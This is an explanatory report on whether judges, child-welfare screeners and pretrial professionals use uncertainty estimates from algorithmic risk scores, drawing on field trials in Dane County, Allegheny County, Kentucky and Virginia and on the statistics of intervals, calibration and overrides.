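# Do Human Decision-Makers Use the Uncertainty Estimates That AI Assessments of People Provide?

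## What an uncertainty estimate about a person is, and what it means to use one

Courts, lenders, hospitals, employers and universities use statistical models to assess people. A model turns recorded facts about a person into a risk score, an estimate of how likely that person is to do or have something, such as miss a court date, default on a loan or have pneumonia. A human usually makes the final decision. Some systems also supply an uncertainty estimate, which is any indication of how much to trust the system's assessment. It can be a range, a confidence score, a spread of ranks or a withheld prediction. Researchers use experiments and field studies to test whether people decide differently when they receive such an estimate. To interpret the results correctly, we need to know when the estimate should have changed the decision.

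### A model scores, a human decides

Pretrial release in the United States is a well-studied example. A judge decides whether to release or detain an arrested person before trial, in many places with a score from an instrument such as the Public Safety Assessment, which combines nine factors. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on such instruments, compares the information available to each. The instrument uses only recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge also has unrecorded facts, such as a show of remorse or a gang tattoo. But a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue can also add noise to the judge's decision. A judge who departs from the score may therefore improve on it by using information the instrument lacks, or do worse by responding to noise.

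To act on a score, the judge needs a decision threshold, the probability at which the better action changes, here from release to detention. The judge cannot set it from data alone, because a lower threshold means detaining more people who would have done nothing wrong, and a higher one means releasing more who go on to offend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore treat the choice as a normative one. Some systems apply thresholds in advance and display only a category such as "high risk". Replacing an exact score with a few categories is called coarsening, and it discards information about how far a defendant is from the threshold. If the threshold is 35%, defendants at 36% and 90% get the same label, although a little favourable evidence should be enough to release the first and far from enough to release the second.

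An override is a human decision that departs from what the system recommends or from what its score implies. Overrides help only when the system is wrong. Automation bias means following a system's output when it is wrong, even though other available information would have shown the error. Selective reliance means following the system more when it is right than when it is wrong. Someone who trusts the system less in every case avoids some of its errors but also rejects some of its correct advice.

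Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the consolidated text that the European Commission publishes, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it (automation bias), interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. The article does not prescribe any particular uncertainty estimate. As of early December 2026, it does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review, the Annex III systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Systems already in use by those dates will be covered only if their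 design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030.

### Probabilities, intervals and confidence scores

A probability already expresses uncertainty about the outcome. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient whose risk of dying within five years is 0.3. A doctor can explain that of 100 people with the same characteristics, about 30 will die in that time and 70 will live, and that nobody can tell which group this patient will be in. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and it would remain even with the best possible model of the recorded facts.

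The 0.3 also describes a group of people, not this patient alone. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) explain this difficulty, which philosophers call the reference class problem, in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*. Everyone belongs to countless groups. A model that groups people by age and blood pressure will give a person a different risk from one that groups them by age and smoking, and neither is the person's "true" risk.

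An interval expresses uncertainty about the probability itself. CRASH, a calculator for patients with traumatic brain injury, gives one hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The usual general method for calculating an interval is the bootstrap. The model's developers draw a new sample from their training data, with replacement, fit the model again and record the new score for the same person. They repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, and the spread of the scores gives the interval. Riley and colleagues did this for a model that predicts death after a heart attack, which they had trained on only 500 patients. One person's score was 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. This kind of uncertainty, which more or better data could reduce, is called epistemic.

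Intervals are easier to think about as numbers of cases. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, ask how many people exactly like this one a researcher would have to observe directly in order to know the risk as precisely as the model does. If p is the score, the average outcome among n such people has variance p(1 − p)/n. Setting that equal to the variance of the model's score and solving for n gives

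n = p(1 − p) / (variance of the score).

The CRASH patient's interval corresponds to roughly 80 similar patients by this formula, and the interval from 8% to 58% corresponds to about 11. The number can be far smaller than the study. Thomassen and colleagues used data on 1,214 heart attack patients, of whom only 28 had arrived at hospital in shock. For a patient in shock, a prediction from a model that included shock as a predictor was effectively based on about 28 similar patients, so telling that patient it came from a study of 1,214 would be misleading. But the measure assumes that the model is correct, and for risks near 0% or 100% it can exceed the number of people in the study.

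A confidence score is a model's estimated probability that its prediction for a person is correct. If a defendant has a 40% chance of offending, the more likely outcome is no offence, so a system can predict "no offence" with 60% confidence. A confidence score calculated this way adds no information to the original probability. In particular, it doesn't show how much evidence the probability is based on. Two defendants with a 40% chance of offending would both get a confidence score of 60%, even if one estimate was based on 20 comparable past cases and the other on 200.

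| Output | What it describes | 20 comparable cases | 200 comparable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | The chance of an offence | 40% | 40% |
| 95% interval | How precisely the data fix that chance | about 19% to 61% | about 33% to 47% |
| Confidence score | The chance that "no offence" is correct | 60% | 60% |

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 40% of the people given a 40% probability have the outcome. Without calibration, an interval is of little use because it describes the precision of an inaccurate estimate. Riley and colleagues reproduce a test of a breast cancer model in which women with an estimated recurrence risk of 20% had an actual risk between 25% and 45%. Yet good calibration across a population does not make any one person's score precise. A model that gave everybody the population average would be perfectly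 calibrated but could not tell two people apart. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few validation studies in the courts measure calibration.

The intervals that systems display usually leave out a large source of doubt, which is that equally accurate models can give the same person different scores. This is called model disagreement or, more technically, predictive multiplicity. Barreñada and colleagues measured it for models that estimate whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They started from data on patients at a hospital in Leuven and trained 59,400 models for each of several training-set sizes, varying the statistical method, the way of measuring tumour size, the treatment of missing values and the hospital that supplied the data. They applied every model to the same 100 patients. With 10,000 training patients, refitting one fixed type of model on fresh samples changed a patient's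 estimated risk over a range of only 4 percentage points on average. Across all the variations, the average range was 39 points, and for one patient it was 99. If surgery was recommended at a risk of 10% or more, an average of 11% of the models gave a patient a different recommendation from the majority, compared with 1% when only the sample changed.

This happened even though the models scored very well at ranking patients with cancer above patients without it, averaging 0.92 to 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The larger training sets were synthetic, generated from about a thousand real patients, and malignancy was common in the data (37%), which widens the ranges. Even so, a narrow interval from one model does not guarantee that another good model would agree. Barreñada and colleagues do not conclude that doctors should discard such models, since a decision rule can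 do good on average even when the scores behind it are unreliable for individuals.

### When an interval should change a decision

Suppose a judge must decide now whether to release or detain someone, knows only the person's score, and counts releasing someone who offends as 65 units of harm and detaining someone who would not have offended as 35. If p is the chance of an offence, release causes 65p units of harm on average and detention causes 35(1 − p). Detention is the better choice when 65p is larger than 35(1 − p), which is true when p is above 35%.

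Now suppose p is uncertain, and the defendant's chance is equally likely to be 20% or 60%. Release then costs 13 or 39 units, an average of 26. Detention costs 28 or 14, an average of 21. These averages are the same as the costs for a defendant whose chance is known to be 40%. Because the costs are linear in p, the calculation depends only on the central probability, not on the width of the interval. A judge in this position who sees a wide interval and decides as before is therefore not making a mistake.

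The central probability does have to be the right one. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his cancer risk were 5% or more. The standard formula, which ignores uncertainty in the model's parameters, gave a risk of 5.1%. Averaging over the whole distribution of plausible risks gave 4.7%, so he would not choose a biopsy. The difference matters mostly for people whose risk is close to a threshold and whose distribution is lopsided. The software should do the averaging, since no patient or doctor could do it by eye.

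Width starts to matter when the human has information of their own. Return to the two defendants with a score of 40% and a detention threshold of 35%. For one of them the score comes from 20 comparable cases, of which 8 ended in an offence, and for the other from 200 cases with 80 offences. On the score alone, the judge should detain both. Suppose, though, that the judge has some unrecorded knowledge of the defendant, and that it is worth ten more comparable cases with one offence among them. Adding the cases together gives

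- (8 + 1) / (20 + 10) = 9/30 = 30%
- (80 + 1) / (200 + 10) = 81/210 = 38.6%

The defendant whose score came from 20 cases should now go free, and the one whose score came from 200 should still stay in detention. The same private knowledge makes up a third of the evidence about the first defendant but only about a twentieth of the evidence about the second. With these numbers, the decision changes at 50 cases, where the pooled estimate is exactly 35%. Both original intervals included the threshold, so a rule of thumb such as "reconsider whenever the interval includes the threshold" would have flagged both defendants, although reconsidering changed only one of the decisions.

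The arithmetic is easy, but deciding how much weight an impression deserves is hard, because no judge knows that it is worth ten cases. If a favourable impression comes from the defendant's age or clean record, the score already reflects it and the judge counts it twice. If it comes from demeanour, it may have no predictive value. A judge who overrates private impressions will do more damage when shown a wide interval than when shown none, because the judge will take the width as permission to rely on them.

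The example also helps in interpreting experiments. In much of the laboratory research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, participants read a written description containing the same facts that the algorithm uses. They have little to add to the score, so an interval gives them little reason to depart from it. If they ignore the interval, that is weak evidence that a judge who has met the defendant would do the same. The same caution applies when researchers replace the single number with a range, as they did in one experiment with pretrial professionals.

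A second reason to care about width is that the human may be able to find out more before deciding. Riley and colleagues suggest checking how much of a person's uncertainty distribution lies on each side of the threshold. A split of 60% to 40% might justify another test. They cite a study of cancer patients starting chemotherapy, in which the researchers identified everyone whose interval overlapped a 20% risk threshold for needing acute care and suggested collecting more information before classifying them. Whether the interval contains the threshold matters more here than how wide it is. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (2025) gives the example of statins, which doctors typically consider once a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease reaches 10%. An interval from 30% to 95% may be acceptable despite its width, because treatment would be considered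 at every value in it. An interval from 5% to 30% is less than half as wide but may not be acceptable, because it contains the threshold. Whether the extra information is worth having also depends on the drawbacks of getting it, which for a detained defendant include more days in jail.

Finally, the human may be able to refer the case to a specialist or a panel. A system can do something similar by abstaining, which means withholding its prediction and leaving the decision to the human (researchers also call this selective prediction or deferral). Barreñada and colleagues mention a possible rule of giving no prediction based on an effective sample of fewer than ten patients. Abstention keeps an unreliable number from the human, but it also withholds any information that number contained. Its value therefore depends on how well people decide unaided, which one study tested with 259 clinicians.

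Some statisticians make a reasonable case against displaying intervals at all. They argue that the probability already conveys the uncertainty that matters to a patient, and that a range around it only complicates the conversation. Thomassen and colleagues cite research suggesting that confidence intervals do little to change how patients perceive their risk but make them worry more. Riley and colleagues want models to provide intervals but don't go so far as to recommend that doctors always share them with patients. The disagreement is partly about audience, because an interval is useful to a doctor who can order another scan but not to a patient with only one treatment option.

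### Three tests of use

The simplest test of whether people use an uncertainty estimate is to give them the same cases with and without it and compare their decisions. A difference shows that they noticed the estimate, but they may have just become more cautious about everyone. If the decisions don't change, researchers still have to check whether participants had private information, a chance to learn more, or someone to refer the case to, because without any of these they had no reason to act on the estimate.

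A more demanding test is whether people override the system more often when its own estimate shows greater uncertainty. A judge who uses the estimate sensibly should be more willing to override a score based on 20 cases than one based on 200. Researchers can check this without knowing how any case turned out. The test's weakness is that the estimate may be poor. If a system reports high confidence in exactly the cases it gets wrong, an official can follow its estimates faithfully and still correct none of its errors.

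The people being assessed are most affected by whether officials override the system mainly when it is wrong, which is the test of selective reliance. Suppose a system recommends the right one of two possible decisions in 80 of 100 cases, and two officials each override 20 of its recommendations. The first overrides at random, reversing on average 16 correct recommendations and 4 wrong ones, and ends with 68 right decisions. The second reverses 8 correct recommendations and 12 wrong ones and ends with 84, although both officials agree with the system 80% of the time.

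Agreement rates therefore do not show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes this point in a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight of the experiments report how often people agreed with the AI, and eight report how often people changed their answer after seeing its advice. Neither measure depends on whether the AI was right. Better measures separate over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Some experiments also record each person's answer before showing the advice, so researchers can count how often people who were initially wrong switched to correct advice and how often people who were initially right rejected wrong advice. Without the initial answer, researchers cannot distinguish someone who reached the AI's conclusion independently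 from someone who copied it. The review lists showing the AI's uncertainty among the interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance, but it cites only one study for this, and 20 of the 22 experiments used novices rather than professionals.

A single outcome cannot show that a risk score was wrong. If the threshold for detention is 35%, detaining a group of defendants who each have a 40% risk of offending is the correct policy, even though 60% of them would not have offended if released. Someone who judges each detention by its outcome will count most of these correct decisions as errors. Researchers have to look at many decisions together and check whether the people officials released despite scores above the threshold offended less often than those scores implied.

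### Outcomes that nobody observes

The data for even that comparison are often incomplete. A court learns whether a defendant offends on release only if a judge releases them. A bank sees defaults only among applicants it approved, and an employer sees the performance only of people it hired. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the selective label problem. It also occurs in medicine. The ovarian tumour data from Leuven, for example, come entirely from patients who had surgery.

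Overrides are especially hard to evaluate because outcomes are missing for only one kind. The result eventually becomes visible when a judge releases a defendant whom the system would have detained, but if the judge detains someone whom the system would have released, nobody finds out whether the detention prevented anything. A study that counts only visible outcomes will therefore miss mistaken detentions, though it can catch mistaken releases.

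Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. This assumption fails if judges detain people for good reasons that are not in the records, because the detained defendants are then riskier than released defendants with the same score. A more reliable method is possible in courts that assign cases to judges at random, where lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Researchers can use the outcomes of people whom only the lenient judges release to estimate what would have happened to similar people whom the strict judges detained. This method does not cover defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains, so researchers must still rely on assumptions about them.

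A decision also may not reveal what the decision-maker predicts. A judge who passes a heavier sentence than the score suggests may agree with the estimated risk but want retribution or deterrence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. It is smaller in bail hearings where judges may legally consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so those hearings are among the better places to study how people use a score.

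## How bail judges and child-welfare screeners override scores shown without uncertainty

Judges and child-welfare workers often override risk scores that come with no uncertainty estimate. Those overrides are the baseline for measuring whether an estimate helps. An estimate can add little if people already override scores mainly when the scores are wrong, but it could add a lot if they override more or less at random, provided they act on the estimate.

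### What the Public Safety Assessment shows a judge

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine factors to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date and one for the risk of a new crime. It also produces a yes-or-no flag for an elevated risk of violent crime. Local rules then combine these results with other considerations, such as the type of charge, into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge mainly chooses between a signature bond, which frees defendants on a signed promise to return, and cash bail, which they must deposit with the court before they can leave jail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the judge there received a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the criminal history and age used to produce them.

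The printout does not show how uncertain the score is. A judge who sees a 4 does not learn how often people with a 4 miss court, or how many past cases that frequency is based on. The uncertainty is considerable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA. When comparing a defendant who will offend with one who will not, these instruments rank the first as riskier 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

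The Associated Press (2019) described a hearing in which Brian Asmus, a court commissioner acting as judge, considered a defendant with three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them from a fight with his fiancée. The man had also missed a court date. Asmus called the decision a close call, said he would go along with the PSA and ordered a signature bond. PBS Wisconsin reported that the man returned to court two months later with no new crimes on his record, but about two months after that he broke the promise he had made under the bond.

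### The randomised trial in Dane County

The first randomised field trial of an algorithmic risk score in bail hearings also took place in Dane County. From the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019, clerks calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only when the case number ended in an even digit. The court numbered cases in order of arrival, so it was random which defendants' printouts the judge received. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family and length of residence. The PSA lacked this information, which gave the judge a possible reason to override it.

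Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 hearings from the first year. The judge gave a signature bond in 705 of the 943 hearings without a printout (74.8%) and in 705 of the 948 with one (74.4%). The defendants' behaviour hardly differed either. Among defendants whose hearings had no printout, about 29% missed a court date and 28% committed a new crime. Among those whose hearings had one, the figures were about 30% and 27%.

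The average stayed steady while the judge's decisions shifted slightly in two opposite directions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared each decision with the recommendation that the PSA gave, or would have given if the judge had received the printout. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge ordered one in 85% of cases without the printout and 89% with it. When it recommended cash bail, the judge ordered that in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. Overall agreement rose from 69.9% to 75.5%. The judge would have agreed with most of the recommendations anyway, so looking only at the hearings with a printout would badly overestimate its influence.

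Even with the printout, the judge overrode about a quarter of the recommendations. In 162 of those 232 overrides, the judge replaced cash bail with a signature bond.

To find out whether the printout made the judge more accurate, the researchers had to deal with missing outcomes. They counted two kinds of error. The judge can demand cash from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or give a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves. Nobody can observe how people who had to post cash would have behaved without it. But the error rate can be written as

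error rate = (share who would behave well on a signature bond) − (share who got one and behaved well) + (share who got one and misbehaved).

Only the first term is unknown. Because printouts were assigned at random, that term is the same in both groups and cancels when one error rate is subtracted from the other. Based on the first-year counts, the error rate with the printout was 1.7 percentage points lower for new crimes and 0.8 points higher for missed court dates. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement on any outcome.

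They also estimated that following the PSA's recommendation in every case would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, significantly so for missed court dates and violent crimes. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge demanded it in 25% when not shown the printout. Many of the additional defendants would have behaved well on a signature bond. This result reflects the recommendation's strict threshold as well as the quality of the underlying scores, because most defendants behave well and the method counts unnecessary cash bail as an error equal to a release that goes wrong.

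In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion from the complete data. Decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among defendants who scored 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond with the printout and 58% without it. New crimes, missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly.

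They offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have sorted defendants poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores for missing court missed it at fairly similar rates. They also suggest that the bail decision had little effect on behavior, estimating that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under one decision and not under another. If that is right, even perfectly chosen overrides would barely have changed the outcomes, so the flat results are weak evidence of how well the judge chose when to override.

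### How good the overrides are

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests the quality of overrides more directly, using 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw two scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation, much as in Dane County, along with a report on the defendant. They overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, detaining 12% of the people it recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those it recommended detaining.

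A judge can override the algorithm's recommendation because they want to release more or fewer people than its designers chose, or because they have a different view of which defendants are risky. Only the second reason tests the judge's skill at prediction, so the researchers isolate it by holding the release rate fixed. They take the judge's misconduct rate, which is the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested, and subtract the rate that the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. A positive difference means that the judge's discretion made decisions less accurate.

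Some people whom the algorithm would have released stayed in detention, so the researchers used the city's near-random assignment of judges to shifts to estimate how they would have behaved. They plotted defendants' misconduct rate under each judge against that judge's release rate, fitted a line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that misconduct would be 14.7% if the court released all defendants and 13.8% if it released only the roughly four-fifths whom the algorithm recommends releasing.

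Suppose a judge also releases four-fifths of defendants, and 16% of those released commit misconduct. That rate is 2.2 percentage points higher than the algorithm's and 1.3 points higher than if the judge had released people at random, because a random group of any size would have the average misconduct rate of 14.7%.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the real judges did worse than the algorithm on this measure and that 69% did worse than a lottery. On average, the judges' overrides added 2.4 percentage points to the misconduct rate. The judges detained 17% of defendants to prevent misconduct, yet the people they released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, higher than the estimated rate if everyone had been released.

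The second figure is less certain than the first, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for the 90%. The algorithm also beats a lottery by only about one point at that release rate, so a judge who does slightly worse than the algorithm can fall below chance. The main finding still holds under different assumptions. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. They got similar results when they counted only violent crimes or weighted each offence by its cost to society.

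This is consistent with the Dane County finding that the judge beat the PSA. In Dane County, researchers compared the judge's decisions with the PSA's actual recommendations, which were stricter. In the mid-Atlantic city, researchers compared rankings at equal release rates. A judge can rank defendants less well than a tool does and still make better decisions by choosing a more sensible threshold for release.

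About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. The estimates are too imprecise to identify individual judges with confidence, so the researchers compared those who very probably did worse than the algorithm with all the others, the more skilled group. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often when defendants had the same scores and similar records. Experience, race, gender and political affiliation did not predict skill, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the more skilled group.

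More and less skilled judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The less skilled judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or with an address in another state, though neither fact was a good predictor of misconduct. They were more willing to release people whose file contained an aggravating factor, such as a perceived threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. After a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other, unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the more skilled judges' rate did not change measurably. In a survey, the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the more skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money.

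These judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which typically took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. Their private information was therefore mostly a few extra lines in a file. Judges who question defendants at length may get better information, or they may only get more information that they could misinterpret.

### Kentucky and Virginia

The comparison with an algorithm is based on the assumption that judges care only about misconduct. By law, that should be their only concern in the mid-Atlantic city, but judges elsewhere have overridden recommendations for reasons that better predictions would not remove.

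Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In 2011 it became one of the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment, The Intercept (2020) reported. The reform also made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. According to figures from the American Constitution Society (2018), the median judge overruled this default about two-thirds of the time. The release rate among these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if all judges had followed the default, but it rose by only four, from 63% to 67%.

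The default had some effect. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases on either side of the score cut-off, before and after the reform, and found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Kentucky had already been scoring defendants, so the recommendation added no new prediction. Albright's explanation is that judges attract less blame if someone they released on a recommendation reoffends.

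The racial gap in detention grew after the reform, according to a paper by Albright that De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) summarise in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Judges in counties with larger white populations followed the default more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Any display that encourages judges to override more would create more opportunities for this disparity.

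In Virginia, judges departed from the scores to protect young defendants. The state's courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared people just on either side of the cut-off for a recommendation against incarceration. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The judges did respond to the recommendations, but they followed fewer than half of them, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

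Youth is one of the strongest predictors of crime, so it raises the score. Many judges also regard it as a reason for mercy, because they consider young people less culpable. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the scores raised the incarceration rate of young defendants by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and that following the scores fully would have raised it by 15 points. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may believe the score completely. Showing that judge an uncertainty interval, whether narrow or wide, would do little to change the decision, because it rests on culpability.

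### The reasons judges give

Interviews show how judges decide when to trust a score. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts, 44% of those who handled pretrial hearings there, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one court.

Judges relied on the scores because they lacked time. One said that when he ran into court without having read the file, he turned to the page with the number. Others used the scores selectively. One judge found them most useful when they were very high or very low and of little help in the middle, where she expected most people to be. She was in effect estimating uncertainty herself from how extreme a score was, which is a poor guide because a middling score can come from thousands of similar cases and an extreme one from very few.

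Judges also overrode scores that seemed wrong for a particular defendant. One judge described rejecting a recommendation of strict conditions for a 62-year-old who had a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine and whose high score came from a long criminal history. She also worried that the score omitted weapons, and Esthappan later watched her detain a low-scoring defendant who had carried a gun with an extended magazine. Both overrides relied on facts about the current case that the score seemed to omit or underweight, and overrides are most likely to help in such cases. It is unknown whether either of these did, and the less skilled judges in the mid-Atlantic city presumably found their own reasons just as convincing.

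Public opinion pushes judges toward detention. They told Esthappan that they feared a defendant they had released would hurt someone and end up on the news, while nobody holds them accountable for detaining a person who would have done no harm. Judges cited low scores to defend unpopular releases. When they wanted to be stricter than the score, they used a stock phrase that began with "despite". An interval could serve the same purposes. For example, a judge who wants to detain someone with a low score could point to the interval's upper end.

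People interviewed about their decisions may not describe what drives those decisions, but the judges' accounts fit the behaviour that Albright measured in Kentucky.

### A faulty score at a child-welfare hotline

Researchers can rarely say that a particular bail score was wrong, but a technical fault allowed them to identify wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped call screeners there decide whether to send a social worker to investigate a report of child abuse or neglect. Its two models use records of past welfare contact, criminal justice, public benefits and behavioural health to estimate each child's risk of removal from home and risk of another report. The tool converts these risks to a scale from 1 to 20 and displays the highest number for any child on the call, with no range or explanation.

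The tool labels a call a "mandatory screen-in" if any child's score for removal from home is 18 or more. Despite the name, a screener can still decline to investigate, but only if a supervisor approves. Screeners don't need approval to investigate a call with a low score.

Some time after launch, the county discovered that the tool was miscalculating some inputs. Live database queries had returned zero for values that were not zero, so the scores could leave out part of a family's history. Some records also changed later for ordinary reasons, such as when an investigation identified a different adult as the perpetrator. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown on screen. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some removal scores were more than 12 points too low.

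The researchers looked at 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out calls that the law required the county to investigate and families already under investigation. Screeners still investigated about 45% of calls after they began using the tool, probably because the county investigates as many cases as it has staff for. But they changed which calls they investigated, and their choices followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones.

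| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct score in the mandatory range, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score in the mandatory range, after the tool | 71% |
| Displayed as mandatory | 66% |
| Displayed as mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, other calls | about 30% |

Screeners overrode a third of the mandatory labels, even though they needed permission to do so, and 43% of the mistaken ones. This shows good but limited selective reliance, because they still investigated more than half of the families with mistaken labels. Some of those families may have had correct scores just below the cut-off and deserved a visit anyway.

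Screeners handled scores that were too low better than scores that were too high. They investigated calls that belonged in the mandatory range at about the same rate whatever score they saw. They treated calls with scores that were too high much like calls with correct scores, except at the top of the scale, where the error made a clear difference. They may have noticed signs of danger more easily than signs of safety. The rules may also have contributed, because screeners could override a low score without permission.

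The results of the investigations support the screeners' choices. Among investigated families with displayed scores from 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose correct score was higher, and for 15% of the others. Nobody knows what social workers would have found in the families that screeners chose not to have investigated.

The screeners may have caught these errors without a warning because they had heard the call, which the models had not used, and could open the county's records to see the history that the faulty queries had missed. At least the longer-serving ones had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues say they cannot tell which of these factors mattered most, or whether newer staff would do as well.

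Screeners who judged each call from the conversation and the records, and gave the score little weight, would have produced much the same pattern without noticing anything wrong with the tool, since the correct score itself summarizes those records. The rise from 58% to 71% suggests that the tool did influence the screeners. Yet they investigated the high-risk calls just as often when the displayed score was low, so the displayed score cannot account for all of the rise. Working with the tool may have taught them to look harder at the records in general, but the data cannot show this.

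### What an uncertainty estimate would have to add

These judges and screeners all overrode scores without being encouraged to. In the mid-Atlantic city, the more skilled judges overrode as often as the less skilled ones, but they differed in which defendants they chose. If showing uncertainty led all the judges there to override more often while choosing defendants the same way, misconduct would probably rise. To help, the display would have to lead people to override fewer scores that deserve trust and more scores where they have useful information that the model lacks.

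An ordinary interval might not have helped screeners at the Allegheny hotline, because the model would have used the false zeros as if they were correct. A bootstrap interval reflects only the limits of the training data, so it could have been narrow even when the score was badly wrong. Screeners who trusted it might have corrected fewer errors than they did with no interval. A warning about the inputs would have been more useful, such as a notice that the tool had found no record of a family with several earlier reports.

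For bail, the most useful uncertainty estimate would show a judge how much evidence a score is based on and which facts it already includes. The judge with the 62-year-old defendant could then have checked whether the score already accounted for his age before she discounted it for that reason. The less skilled judges would need more than this, because an uncertainty interval can't show that a missing telephone number predicts very little.

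## A range instead of a single number: an experiment with pretrial professionals

Bail instruments usually report one number or category, so a simple way to show uncertainty is to replace the number with a range. Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025), in *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, tested this with 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence attorneys across the United States. They read case descriptions and made release decisions. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either a single probability (30%, 40% or 50%) or the range 30%–50%. The presentation did not affect the decisions.

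Rodriguez (2022) described the design in *URSP Student Ashley Rodriguez Examines the Effects of Presentation of Pretrial Risk* while still recruiting. The eight versions of the case differed in the risk shown and in whether the offence was violent, and they imitated the information these professionals typically receive for a pretrial hearing. Rodriguez found participants through their offices' public contact details and through professional associations, so the sample consisted of volunteers.

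Some participants interpreted the number subjectively, and others made up their own criteria for risk. Two people can agree that a defendant has a 40% risk but disagree about whether that is high or moderate. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that pretrial professionals need more training in interpreting risk information. Training could correct a misunderstanding of what 40% means, but it could not settle how high a risk justifies detention. That decision threshold is a choice, and prosecutors and defence attorneys will probably choose differently.

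### Why the result says little about ranges

The midpoint of the range is 40%. Someone who must decide at once and knows only the score should go by the central probability, so a change from 40% to 30%–50% gives them no reason to decide differently. The three single numbers also average 40%, so combining them doesn't create a contrast with the range either.

Suppose that participants use the number exactly as they should, and that their thresholds for detention are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Then 30% would detain a defendant with a 30% risk, 40% at a 40% risk, and 50% at a 50% risk. The average detention rate across the three single numbers would be 40%. Participants who saw the range and took its midpoint would also detain 40% of the time, so the experiment would find no effect of presentation, just as it would if everyone had ignored the numbers.

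Comparing the 30% group with the 50% group would separate these explanations. If participants were stricter at 50%, they were using the number, and their response to the range would be worth studying. If they treated 30% and 50% alike, we can learn little about ranges from the experiment, because people who do not react to a 20-point change in the risk will hardly react to how precisely it is stated. The study's abstract gives one result for presentation as a whole and does not compare these two groups. Some participants made up their own criteria, which suggests that they, at least, gave the number little weight.

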